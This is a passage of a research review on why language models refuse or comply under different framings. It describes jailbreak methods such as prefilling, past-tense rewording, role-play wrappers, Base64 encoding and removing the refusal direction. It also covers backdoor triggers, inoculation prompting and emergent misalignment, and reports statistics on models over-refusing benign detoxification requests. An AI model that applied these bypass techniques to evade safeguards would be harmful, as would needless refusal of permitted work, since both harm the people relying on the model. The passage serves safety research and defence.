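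The same asymmetry appeared when the researchers planted wrong claims in problems the model had solved correctly. Qwen2.5-72B adopted 83.3% of the claims placed in its own reasoning but at most 3.3% of those attributed to an outside role. Adding one sentence that told the model to trust its memory without checking removed most of the role tag's protection, raising the adoption rate for outside-role claims to 70%.

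These results fit the probe experiments. A wrong multiplication looks much the same whoever writes it, so the tag is the best clue to its source. Conversational requests and written-out reasoning have recognizable styles, which can override a tag.

### Content, role and the instruction to continue

A transcript shows a model what earlier replies contained and who gave them, and it often implies that the model should continue in the same way. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these influences in emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving reckless financial advice, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning is the usual cause, but examples in the prompt alone can also cause it.

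Each prompt contained eight harmful answers about either finance or extreme sports. The researchers presented them either as sample answers for the model to imitate or, with the same wording, as excerpts from documents. They then asked 64 other questions. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate of misaligned replies was higher with the sample answers than with the documents, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for extreme sports. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

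The format of the examples was not the cause. Question-and-answer formatting had no effect when the prompt presented the pairs as bad examples or as somebody else's case. What mattered was an invitation to continue in the same way, as a second test on 35 questions unrelated to money or physical risk showed:

| Text in the prompt | Instruction | Misaligned, finance (%) | Misaligned, sports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
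| Harmful | None | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmful | Continue in the same way | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Harmless | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmless | Continue in the same way | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Neither the harmful text nor the instruction to continue had much effect alone. Without the instruction, at most 4.8% of replies were misaligned, whether the harmful answers appeared as the model's own earlier turns or as tool results. With the instruction, the effect of the role tag depended on the model. Gemini's rate rose by about 45 percentage points in either role. Grok 4.1's rate reached 35.2% for finance and 19.0% for sports when the answers were in its own earlier turns, but stayed below 2% when they came from a tool.

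GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between sample answers and documents, so not all models have this weakness. In Gemini, a system message that described the harmful text as untrusted evidence cut the misalignment rate from between 40.0 and 56.2% to zero in all four tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sample answers and documents also give the model different tasks, so the main comparison does not isolate the effect of a single tag. The questions were also harmless, so the experiment measured how bad behavior spreads, not how often models grant harmful requests.

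### Tags that mark unsafe text

Developers can also create a label and decide what it will mean. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues scored training text with a reward model, which estimates how acceptable people would find the text. They trained the language model to predict text given its score. Of the five training objectives they compared, this one best balanced avoiding undesirable text with keeping the model capable. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that each sentence or line began with a token for "good" or "bad", depending on whether its score passed a threshold. In the tests on toxicity and personal data, the researchers blocked both tokens while the model was writing, so it could not switch labels partway through.

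In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) labelled only the unsafe text. They scored passages for safety and inserted copies of a warning token at random positions in the unsafe ones, amounting to 5% of each passage's length. Because the token never appeared in safe text, the model learned to predict it when the text was becoming unsafe.

Safe Beam Search steers the model using the probability it assigns to the warning token, without putting that token in the prompt. As the model writes, the program keeps several possible continuations and checks how likely the warning token is to come next in each. It discards the half where the warning token is most likely and keeps the most likely continuations from the rest.

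The researchers tested this on 1.7-billion-parameter models. After safety tuning, all versions complied with almost no harmful requests, regardless of their pretraining. They differed only after further fine-tuning on harmless math problems, which can accidentally weaken safety tuning.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after math fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8 |
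| With unsafe text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6 |
| With refusals added | 25.1 |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0 |
| With the warning tag added | 8.4 |

Removing all the unsafe text made the model less safe, perhaps because it had no examples of how to respond to such material. The other data changes account for 18.8 points of the improvement, and adding the tag accounts for the remaining 11.6 points.

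Maini and colleagues also tested a version that used the tag only during fine-tuning. Its attack success rate was about 30%, and they concluded that the tag needs to be present from pretraining. But this version had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, so its result should be compared with 38.8%, the rate for standard pretraining without the tag. Adding the tag during fine-tuning therefore lowered the rate by about 9 points from 39%, while adding it during pretraining lowered the rate by about 12 points from 20%. Adding it early still looks better, but by less than comparing 30% with 8.4% suggests.

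### A label as a detector

A model can also learn to flag harm without changing what it writes. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, fine-tuned three small open models to predict a special token during harmful replies. The training minimized a weighted sum of three quantities:

loss = a × (change in harmless replies) + b × (change in text after the flag) + c × (failure to predict the flag)

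The first two measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model. Keeping them small leaves the model's writing largely unchanged. The third trains the model to predict the flag both early and later in a harmful reply. None of this makes the model refuse, so the company that runs the service has to monitor the flag's probability and block the reply if that probability passes a threshold. The thresholds were 0.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5 and 1% for Mistral.

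The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the model refused or the flag's probability passed the threshold. On 159 harmful prompts, the method stopped nearly all attacks that used prefill or sampled up to 16 replies to the same request. It also worked in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, although the training data contained only single exchanges.

The detector was less reliable against attackers who could alter the model's internals. Removing the activation pattern associated with refusal also defeated the flag in Mistral and Phi, though not in Llama. Anyone with that much access could ignore the flag anyway. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a simpler design that put the flag only at the start of the reply. It did about as well in most tests, but was much worse at restoring protection to a model that an attacker had fine-tuned on harmful examples.

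### Labels that become switches by accident

A model can learn to depend on a label that its developers never meant it to use. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models from three families on multiple-choice questions. In every training example, the correct option had a note such as "Reward: 5" and the wrong options had a zero. All the training answers were correct, so a model could succeed either by solving the question or by following the note.

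When the researchers moved the high number to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100% of the time. Models trained without notes chose it only 12 to 16% of the time in the main comparison. A nonsense word worked as well as "Reward", so the dependence came from the pattern in the training data, not the word's meaning. With the notes removed, the models still answered 72 to 78% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem.

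The effect was much stronger when the notes had been more reliable in training. Qwen3-8B followed a misleading note on a set of science questions 5.3% of the time if the notes in training had been right half the time, and 94.6% if they had always been right. Telling the models to ignore the notes hardly helped. Qwen3 still followed 97.0% of the misleading ones, and Gemma followed all of them.

Some researchers create this kind of dependence on purpose, to contain bad behavior. In inoculation prompting, they fine-tune a model on flawed data together with a prompt that explicitly asks for the flaw. The model learns to associate the bad behavior with the prompt and mostly behaves well when the prompt is absent. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that other prompts can bring the behavior back. In one experiment without a system prompt, inoculated models gave misaligned answers 2% of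 the time, versus 11% for models without inoculation. With some other prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13%. Even a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless character made one set of inoculated models behave worse.

Even when the trained trigger is an invented token instead of ordinary words, a prompt does not have to match it exactly to bring the behavior back. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every test prompt that contained the token increased misalignment. Prompts that negated the original instruction or replaced the token with English synonyms often did too, though the strength of their effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts bring the behavior back more strongly when they produce activations closer to those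 of the original training prompt, and similarity in activations predicts the strength of the effect better than similarity in wording.

### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone has deliberately trained into a model to appear often when a certain trigger is in the prompt and rarely otherwise. Framing works through what a model has learned about language in general, so an outsider can find a working frame by trial and error. A backdoor trigger can be arbitrary, and a safety test that doesn't include it will usually find nothing wrong. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked models with five kinds of backdoor to name their triggers. The models at first scored at most 0.008 on a scale from 0 (no overlap with the true trigger) to 1 (an exact match). After reinforcement learning that rewarded guesses for reproducing the hidden behavior, they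 scored between 0.54 and 1.00. A filter that searched incoming prompts for the recovered triggers then classified 95.6% of test prompts correctly on average. The method requires the defender to know what kind of misbehavior to look for, though not what triggers it, so it is better suited to checking a specific suspicion than to showing that a model has no backdoor.

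## Why does a model answer a reframed request it would otherwise refuse?

Role-play and forced multiple choice get past refusals even in models with no planted trigger, so the weakness must come from ordinary training. Wei and colleagues offered two explanations in 2023. Safety training may compete with the rest of a model's training, and it may cover fewer kinds of requests. Researchers have since studied the internals of open models to find where refusals form and how framing affects them.

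### Competing objectives

An attacker can write a prompt that makes a model's training to predict text and follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Wei and colleagues built two kinds of these prompts. In the first, they told the model to begin its reply with a particular harmless-looking sentence. Ignoring that instruction would go against the model's training to follow instructions, and a refusal rarely follows such a sentence in ordinary text. In the second, they set style rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal.

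Both attacks had controls. When the required opening was a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. When reversed style rules encouraged apologies, GPT-4 gave no harmful answer to any prompt in the test set. The attacks therefore depended on what the extra instructions asked for, not on their mere presence. The role-play results fit this, since task instructions alone raised harmful compliance more than a persona or a scenario did.

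However, this explanation doesn't predict well which prompts will work. Almost every prompt contains some instruction, so almost any success can count as a conflict of objectives after the fact. It also doesn't explain why refusing a larger request first makes some Anthropic models more willing to answer and the strongest OpenAI and Google models less willing.

### Safety training that covers less than ability

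Wei and colleagues' second explanation was mismatched generalization, meaning that a model can have an ability from pretraining that its safety training did not cover. Their main example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow instructions written in Base64, but their safety training probably contained few such requests. Encoding the request worked better than asking for an encoded answer, and doing both worked best.

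Reframing a request helps an attacker only if the model can do the task in its new form. The small model in Bin Safi's tests rarely refused encoded requests but complied with none. GPT-4 was more capable, which gave attackers more to exploit. Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not fix the problem, because a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. The role-play tests give some evidence against a simple version of that prediction, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama resisted better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

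*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) exposed a similar gap with a much smaller change. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, then repeated the test with the future tense. An attack counted as a success if any of 20 rewordings of a request drew a harmful reply.

| Model | Direct request (%) | Past tense (%) | Future tense (%) |
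|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |

These models are old, and the figures overstate how well the attack works. A single rewording worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. With Llama-3 70B as a second judge, the success rate over 20 tries was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude. Some rewordings also changed what was being requested, as when a request to write a harmful post became a question about how people had encouraged such behavior. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that many of the o1 models' answers would have been less useful to an attacker than the judges' labels suggested.

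Rewording a harmful request in the past tense gets past refusals more often than rewording it in the future tense. The size of the change doesn't easily explain this, because it is about the same for both. "Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" suggests that safety training may have contained more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. Its results don't settle which explanation is right.

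They also tested the explanation by adding the missing cases to the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of half the requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. Then they attacked the model with the other half of the requests.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Attack success, past tense (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
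|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

The gap closed, as the explanation predicts, and Chen and colleagues later closed the gap for quizzes in the same way. But the last column suggests that the model partly learned to refuse more in general. The 2% mix is the best evidence that it also learned something narrower, since attack success fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only 3.

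### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Mismatched generalization concerns which prompts safety training covers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report that safety training mostly changes the beginning of the reply, a pattern they call shallow alignment.

The probability of a whole harmful reply is a product:

p(reply | request) = p(first token | request) × p(rest | request, first token)

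Suppose that before safety tuning, a model starts a harmful reply with a probability of 0.5 and, once it has produced the first token, continues with a probability of 0.9. The harmful reply appears 45% of the time. If safety tuning lowers the first probability to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9, the harmful reply appears less than 0.1% of the time and the model passes its safety tests. But anything that supplies the first token raises the rate to 90%.

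Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, which have had pretraining but no safety tuning. They measured how much each pair's predictions differed at each token of prewritten harmful answers. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

Even the base models, which had no safety training, gave far fewer harmful answers when their replies began with a refusal phrase. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but when the researchers started its replies with one of five refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The models continued the refusals because texts that begin with a refusal usually go on to refuse.

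Conversely, when its response was started with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues traced the pattern to how developers collect training examples. People who write sample replies don't write ones that begin to help with a crime and then decline. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses from the first word almost never produces a partly harmful reply that could be penalized. To supply the missing examples, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals to 256 harmful requests, half the time putting up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The same prefills then succeeded only 2.8 to 4.5% of the time, and the model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

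Shallow alignment explains well why prefilling a reply works, but it only partly explains why framing does. A role-play prompt doesn't supply the start of the reply, so the model still generates the first token itself, and something in the prompt must change which token that is.

### One direction for refusal, another for harm

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers can average the hidden states for one set of prompts, subtract the average for another set, and get a direction that separates the two sets.

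In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction linked to refusal by comparing hidden states on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests in each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters. They read the states at the template tokens between the user's request and the reply. Adding the direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests, while removing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

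The harmful requests in that comparison were also the ones the models refused, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by examining harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the hidden states grouped by harm, so an accepted harmful request was grouped with the other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, a few template tokens later, the states grouped by whether the model would refuse, and the same request was grouped with the accepted ones.

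The directions that Zhao and colleagues extracted at these two places were nearly unrelated in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Adding either one made a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions had different effects.

To tell the harm direction from the refusal direction, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, worded so that the model would answer with an agreeable word if the request was harmful and "No" if it was harmless. For a harmless request such as baking a cake, adding the harm direction switched the answer to the agreeable word, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harm direction changes how the model classifies the request, and the refusal direction pushes it toward the language of refusing.

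Some jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal reading and left the harm reading high. In those cases the model did not mistake the request for a harmless one. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that this depends on the attack. In Llama-3.1-8B, just before the reply began:

| Type of attack | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | High | Suppressed |
| Request reworded by another model | Suppressed | Active |
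| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona row resembles competing objectives, since the model detects the harm but something outweighs it. In the code row, the model barely detects the harm, which resembles mismatched generalization. The prompts in the middle row succeeded while the refusal reading was active, which is hard to explain if that reading decides the outcome.

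Chua and colleagues also measured the hidden states during the reply. While the model was writing the harmful answer, both readings became strong again under the persona and rewording attacks, but recovered only moderately under the code attack. By then the reply was under way, and shallow safety training does little to teach a model to stop partway through.

### Refusal involves more than one direction

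The middle row is easier to understand if no single direction captures all of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the single-direction idea in 2025. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that families of directions can each control refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of requests beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly unrelated. Adding any of them still had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model declined, for instance by citing a policy or asking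 for context.

Joad and colleagues then broke the hidden states into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each state using only a few active features. One group of features appeared in many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to particular kinds.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a similar pattern when they compared two kinds of refusal. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked for something the model could not know, such as a fact about an invented person, another asked for something unsafe, and the other two were answerable versions of these. At the layer where the two refusal directions were closest, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across six models.

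A classifier trained to detect safety refusals from the model's hidden states also recognized knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues describe both kinds of refusal as sharing a commitment to decline, with later layers specifying the reason.

A shared component would help explain why one wrapper can remove refusals of many unrelated requests, even harmless ones. It also means measuring along one direction can miss part of what a frame changes.

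### What role-play does to the harm signal

Chowdhury and colleagues, who compared role-play wrappers part by part, also measured the model's hidden states for each harmful request and its harmless twin. They recorded these states over the words of the request and over the template tokens that open the reply, which are the last tokens the model processes before it starts writing. At each location, they subtracted the average state for the harmless twins from the average for the harmful requests. The difference is a vector called the harmful–benign contrast, and its length measures how strongly the model's state depends on whether the request is harmful.

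They calculated the contrast first for plain requests, which gave a reference, r. Then they put the same pairs inside a wrapper and got a second contrast, d. The projection of d onto r shows how much of the original contrast is left:

share kept = (d · r) / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and adding the products. As an example with two numbers per list instead of thousands, suppose r is (10, 0). If d is (8, 3), the share kept is 80/100, or 0.8. If d is (1, 2), the share is 10/100, or 0.1. A share near 1 means the wrapper left the contrast about as strong as before along its original direction.

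Using AdvBench, Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests remained in the late layers of three models after the requests were wrapped. For requests that the models refused when plain but not when wrapped, 75 to 80% of the difference remained over the request, but only 9 to 14% remained at the start of the reply.

The missing system message complicated some of the behavioral results, but it does not explain this. Gemma had no system message in either condition and kept 0.80 over the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply.

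Two features of the design partly explain the contrast between those numbers. A model processes text from left to right, so the task instructions, which came after the request, could not affect the states over the request. Part of the 0.75 to 0.80 therefore follows from the order of the prompt. Also, when a model is about to answer both the harmful request and its twin, its states at the start of the reply should be more alike, so the low number is partly another measure of what the model did.

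In failed attacks, where the model kept refusing inside the wrapper, the share at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. This was two to three times as high as in the successful attacks, but still a loss of about 70%. Role-play seems to weaken the signal in general, and the model tends to stop refusing when the signal weakens further.

### What prefill does

Prefill is a simpler case because it leaves the prompt unchanged. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested a short, agreeable prefill on four small open models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. It cut the refusal rate on harmful requests to 5% or less in all four, three of which had refused at least 98% of the requests without it. It was less effective on two larger models, where refusals fell from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3-medium (14 billion parameters).

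Kwon trained a probe to read harm from the last token of the prompt. On requests that the four small models went on to answer, its scores averaged 0.91 to 0.98, about as high as on the ones they refused without the prefill. The prefill comes after the prompt, so it could not have lowered these scores, but they do show that the models registered the harm strongly and complied anyway. With a weaker prefill, which left 41 refusals and 29 compliant replies, higher harm scores went with refusal somewhat more often than chance, so the harm reading still had some influence until a stronger prefill overwhelmed it.

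The probe worked best on the phrasing it had learned from, averaging 0.97 on AdvBench requests but only 0.49 on unsafe prompts from another benchmark. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns more generally that such directions can pick up surface wording, so good scores on familiar data can be misleading.

Kwon added the harm direction back at different positions in Qwen2.5-1.5B's reply to find where the outcome depended on the harm signal. Adding it over the first half of a short window, consisting of the prefill and the next 18 tokens, restored refusal in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it over the whole window (41%). Adding it over the second half restored refusal in only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the very start of the reply restored 9%. The outcome therefore depends on more than one token in the early part of the reply. Adding the direction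 only to the words the model had generated, and not to the prefill, restored almost no refusals.

The prefill may switch off a safety mechanism, or the model may just continue the text in front of it. To distinguish between these explanations, Kwon used a base model, which has no safety tuning to switch off. The experiment blocked the early reply from drawing on the prefill through attention, the part of the network that carries information between tokens. A control blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

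| Model | Harmful content with prefill (%) | Prefill blocked (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat version | 51 | 18 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base version | 64 | 25 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 68 | 30 | 66 |

Blocking the prefill had much the same effect on the base model and the safety-tuned chat model, which suggests that the prefill works through ordinary text continuation. But the block also raised the chat model's refusal rate from 3% to 24%, and more of the probability it freed went to refusal words than in the base model. Safety tuning had left a weak tendency to refuse, which the prefill normally outweighs.

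This explanation agrees with Qi and colleagues' observation that base models continued a refusal once it had begun. But it rests on one independent researcher's experiments, mostly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the blocked pathway accounts for only part of the attack. It also cannot be applied directly to role-play, where the frame acts before the model begins its reply.

### Putting refusal back

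If a frame or a prefill works by changing the model's internal state, undoing the change should bring refusal back. Kwon calculated the average difference between the model's early-reply states when it refused and when a prefill had made it comply, and added that difference during new attacks. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, suppressed refusal by pushing the hidden states toward a compliant persona, then removed that persona direction two layers later.

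| What the researchers restored | Model | Refusal under attack (%) | After the repair (%) | After a random change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-reply state of a refusal | Qwen2.5-1.5B | about 0 | 74 | 0 |
| Early-reply state of a refusal | Phi-3-mini | 0 | 69 | 2 |
| State without the compliant persona | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 85.9 | 1.6 |
| State without the compliant persona | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 75.7 | 32.3 |

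Kwon tested the Qwen repair on 100 requests not used to calculate it. The repair raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%, so it did more than make the model refuse everything. In an earlier attempt, replacing the state at the start of the reply with an average state from harmful requests restored refusal every time, but so did the control, an average state from harmless requests, because any large disturbance there undid the prefill's effect.

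Zhong and Li give more prominence to a higher figure for Llama, 96.8%, but they got it by removing the persona direction at the same layer where they had added it, which mostly cancels their own change. The later repair in the table is more informative because the added persona had by then passed through further processing. They also found that adding the refusal direction at an early layer did not restore refusal, while adding it at late layers partly did. On their reading, the model computes a refusal and the persona keeps it from reaching the output. Their experiments changed hidden states directly and used no role-play prompts, so this explanation of role-play is possible but not yet tested. Suppressing refusal also didn't reliably produce harmful answers, since 56.2% of Llama's replies in that condition were incoherent or otherwise degenerate.

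Repairs also worked on real role-play prompts, but with a larger drawback. Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part of the harmful–benign contrast back at the start of the reply. Their best settings restored refusal in every case, but this result is exploratory because they chose the settings using the same requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, they then tested requests they had set aside. They replaced the output of three attention heads, which are units that work in parallel, with what those heads produce when the scenario is absent. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, and replacing random heads did not have this effect.

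But cancelling the average effect of a scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. These repairs partly restore a general tendency to refuse requests, whether harmful or not, as one would expect if the different kinds of refusal share a component.

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that the harm and refusal readings rise together on harmful requests, both before the reply and during its first 32 tokens. Across four kinds of attack, the average success rate fell by more than three quarters in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and over-refusal did not increase. The fine-tuning also included ordinary refusal training, so linking the two readings may not account for the whole drop.

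Most of these internal experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Chua and colleagues extended their analysis and training to two models of about that size. None of the internal measurements come from GPT, Claude or Gemini models, because outside researchers can't read those models' hidden states. The evidence for those models is behavioral, and much of it, including the tests by Wei and colleagues and the past-tense study, dates from 2023 and 2024.

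## How does asking for an explanation differ from asking for the content?

Suppose a moderator wants a language model's help with a post that insults a religious group. The moderator could make any of four requests with the same hateful words in the prompt, but a full answer to each would provide something different.

| Request | Deliverable | New hateful text? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why the post is hateful | Reasons, including who the target is and which words do the harm | No, though the reply may quote the post |
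| Classify the post | A category, such as "hateful" | No |
| Rewrite the post without the hate | A civil version of the post | No, if the rewrite succeeds |
| Write another post like it | A second hateful post | Yes |

A prompt bypasses a refusal only if it gets the model to produce the content it refused, which here is the second hateful post. If the model declines to write that post but agrees to explain the first, the user hasn't bypassed its refusal, because asking for an explanation is a different request.

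A request should be classified by what it asks the model to produce, whatever verb it uses. A request to "explain" a kind of hate by composing new examples belongs in the last row of the table. The same applies to replies. Jordan told the judges in the door-in-the-face experiments to count material as supplied even if the reply labeled it educational, and to count an offer to do a different task as a refusal.

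Jordan sorted requests by whether they asked for an operational or an inert deliverable. An operational deliverable, such as a procedure, a script, a template or an analysis of a system's weaknesses, could act on the world. An inert deliverable is an opinion or explanation that exists only as prose. The line is not always clear. Two OpenAI models assigned the same category to 92.0% of 2,490 prompts, but an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model did so for only 75.9% of 399 cases in which the tested model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

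### Rewriting refused requests as requests for explanations

Jordan then kept the topic of the requests but changed what they asked for. The experiment started from 400 pairs of a model and a benchmark request that the model sometimes refused. None of the requests came from the benchmarks' clearly harmful prompts. The classifiers unanimously labeled 324 of them operational, and 265 of those had an acceptable model-written version asking for an explanation of the same topic. Jordan sent each rewritten request four times.

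The models always answered 263 of the 265 rewrites, in the sense that the two judges never agreed that a reply was a refusal. Of the other two rewrites, a model refused one once, and a provider's filter blocked the other. If replies on which the judges disagreed also count as refusals, the number of rewrites always answered falls to 257.

Some improvement would have happened anyway. Jordan had picked requests with mixed results, and a request that a model refused once in four tries may well get four answers the next time, an effect known as regression to the mean. To estimate its size, Jordan treated all refusal rates as equally likely at first, updated that assumption with each request's record, and calculated the chance of a full set of answers. For requests with four replies in each round, the method gives these chances:

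| Refusals in the first four replies | Chance of no refusal in the next four (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 4.0 |

Without any rewriting, the models would have answered about 29 of the 265 requests every time, with a likely range of 20 to 39. A more generous estimate, based on a fresh test of the original requests, allows for 82, still far below 263.

Wording is harder to rule out as the cause, because each rewrite changed both how the request was phrased and what it asked for. Jordan did not run a control that paraphrased each request while still asking for the usable content, which would have separated the two. The past-tense and role-play experiments showed that wording alone can matter a great deal, so even a near-total effect does not prove that the change in what was asked for was responsible.

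The experiment also covers a narrow group of requests. All were borderline enough that the model sometimes answered, and Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 249 of the 400 pairs. The result is good evidence that models will discuss topics on which they sometimes refuse practical help, but it is little evidence about how they respond when asked to explain seriously dangerous subjects.

### Carrying out an activity or analyzing it

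Chowdhury and colleagues made a smaller change. They used one of their role-play wrappers without the persona and varied the instruction that introduced the harmful request, keeping the rest of the wrapper the same, including the task instructions at the end. They told Llama-3.1-8B to help carry out the activity in three versions and to analyze it in three matching versions.

Llama refused every sampled request when the instruction was about carrying out the activity. When the instruction asked for an analysis, 53.1 to 81.2% of its replies were harmful compliance. Jordan's rewrites asked for explanations and got them, but many of Llama's supposed analyses contained harmful content, so calling the task an analysis had worked as framing.

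One experiment tested whether certain attention heads in Llama distinguish acting from analyzing. Copying the output of these heads from each "carry out" prompt into the matching "analyze" prompt lowered harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 percentage points. Copying the output of random heads changed it by at most 3.1 points.

Copying the heads' output from one analysis prompt to another lowered harmful compliance by 12.5 percentage points in one case and raised it by 25 in another. This should have made little difference if the heads tracked the distinction between acting and analyzing, so they respond at least partly to the particular words. The sample had only 32 requests, so a 25-point change is eight replies. Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that they had not isolated a stable difference between acting and analyzing, and the 28-point spread among the three analysis wordings supports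 their caution.

### Mistaking a quotation for an attack

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Cheese comes from milk" uses the word "cheese", while "'Cheese' has six letters" mentions it. People also mention language when they quote a hateful claim to rebut it. The moderator's first three requests mention the hateful post, and a model that doesn't distinguish mention from use may refuse them.

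Even with the use–mention distinction, we still need to compare what each request asks the model to produce. If a model writes a new hateful post and puts it in quotation marks, it has arguably only mentioned the words, but anyone can remove the marks and publish the post.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested models on hateful statements and on replies that experts had written to counter them. GPT-4 mistook 20.0% of the replies for uses of hateful language, and 4.4% of the hateful statements for mentions of it. When asked to detect hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies. It wrongly flagged 10.2% of replies to misinformation.

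The two errors tended to occur together. Across both topics, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.5% of those it had correctly read as mention. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. The models are old, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest, but newer models have made similar mistakes in other tasks.

One such task is detoxification, the third row of the moderator's table. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models toxic posts with an instruction to remove the toxicity and preserve the meaning. They treated the toxicity of the post and the acceptability of the instruction as separate questions, so refusing an acceptable instruction counted as a false refusal however toxic the post was.

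False refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3-30B on one English dataset to 32.5% for Mixtral on another. Mixtral's rate on a third dataset was only 3.7% with the same instruction, so the posts themselves made a large difference. These rates include replies that did the rewriting but added moral advice, so they are higher than the rates of outright refusal.

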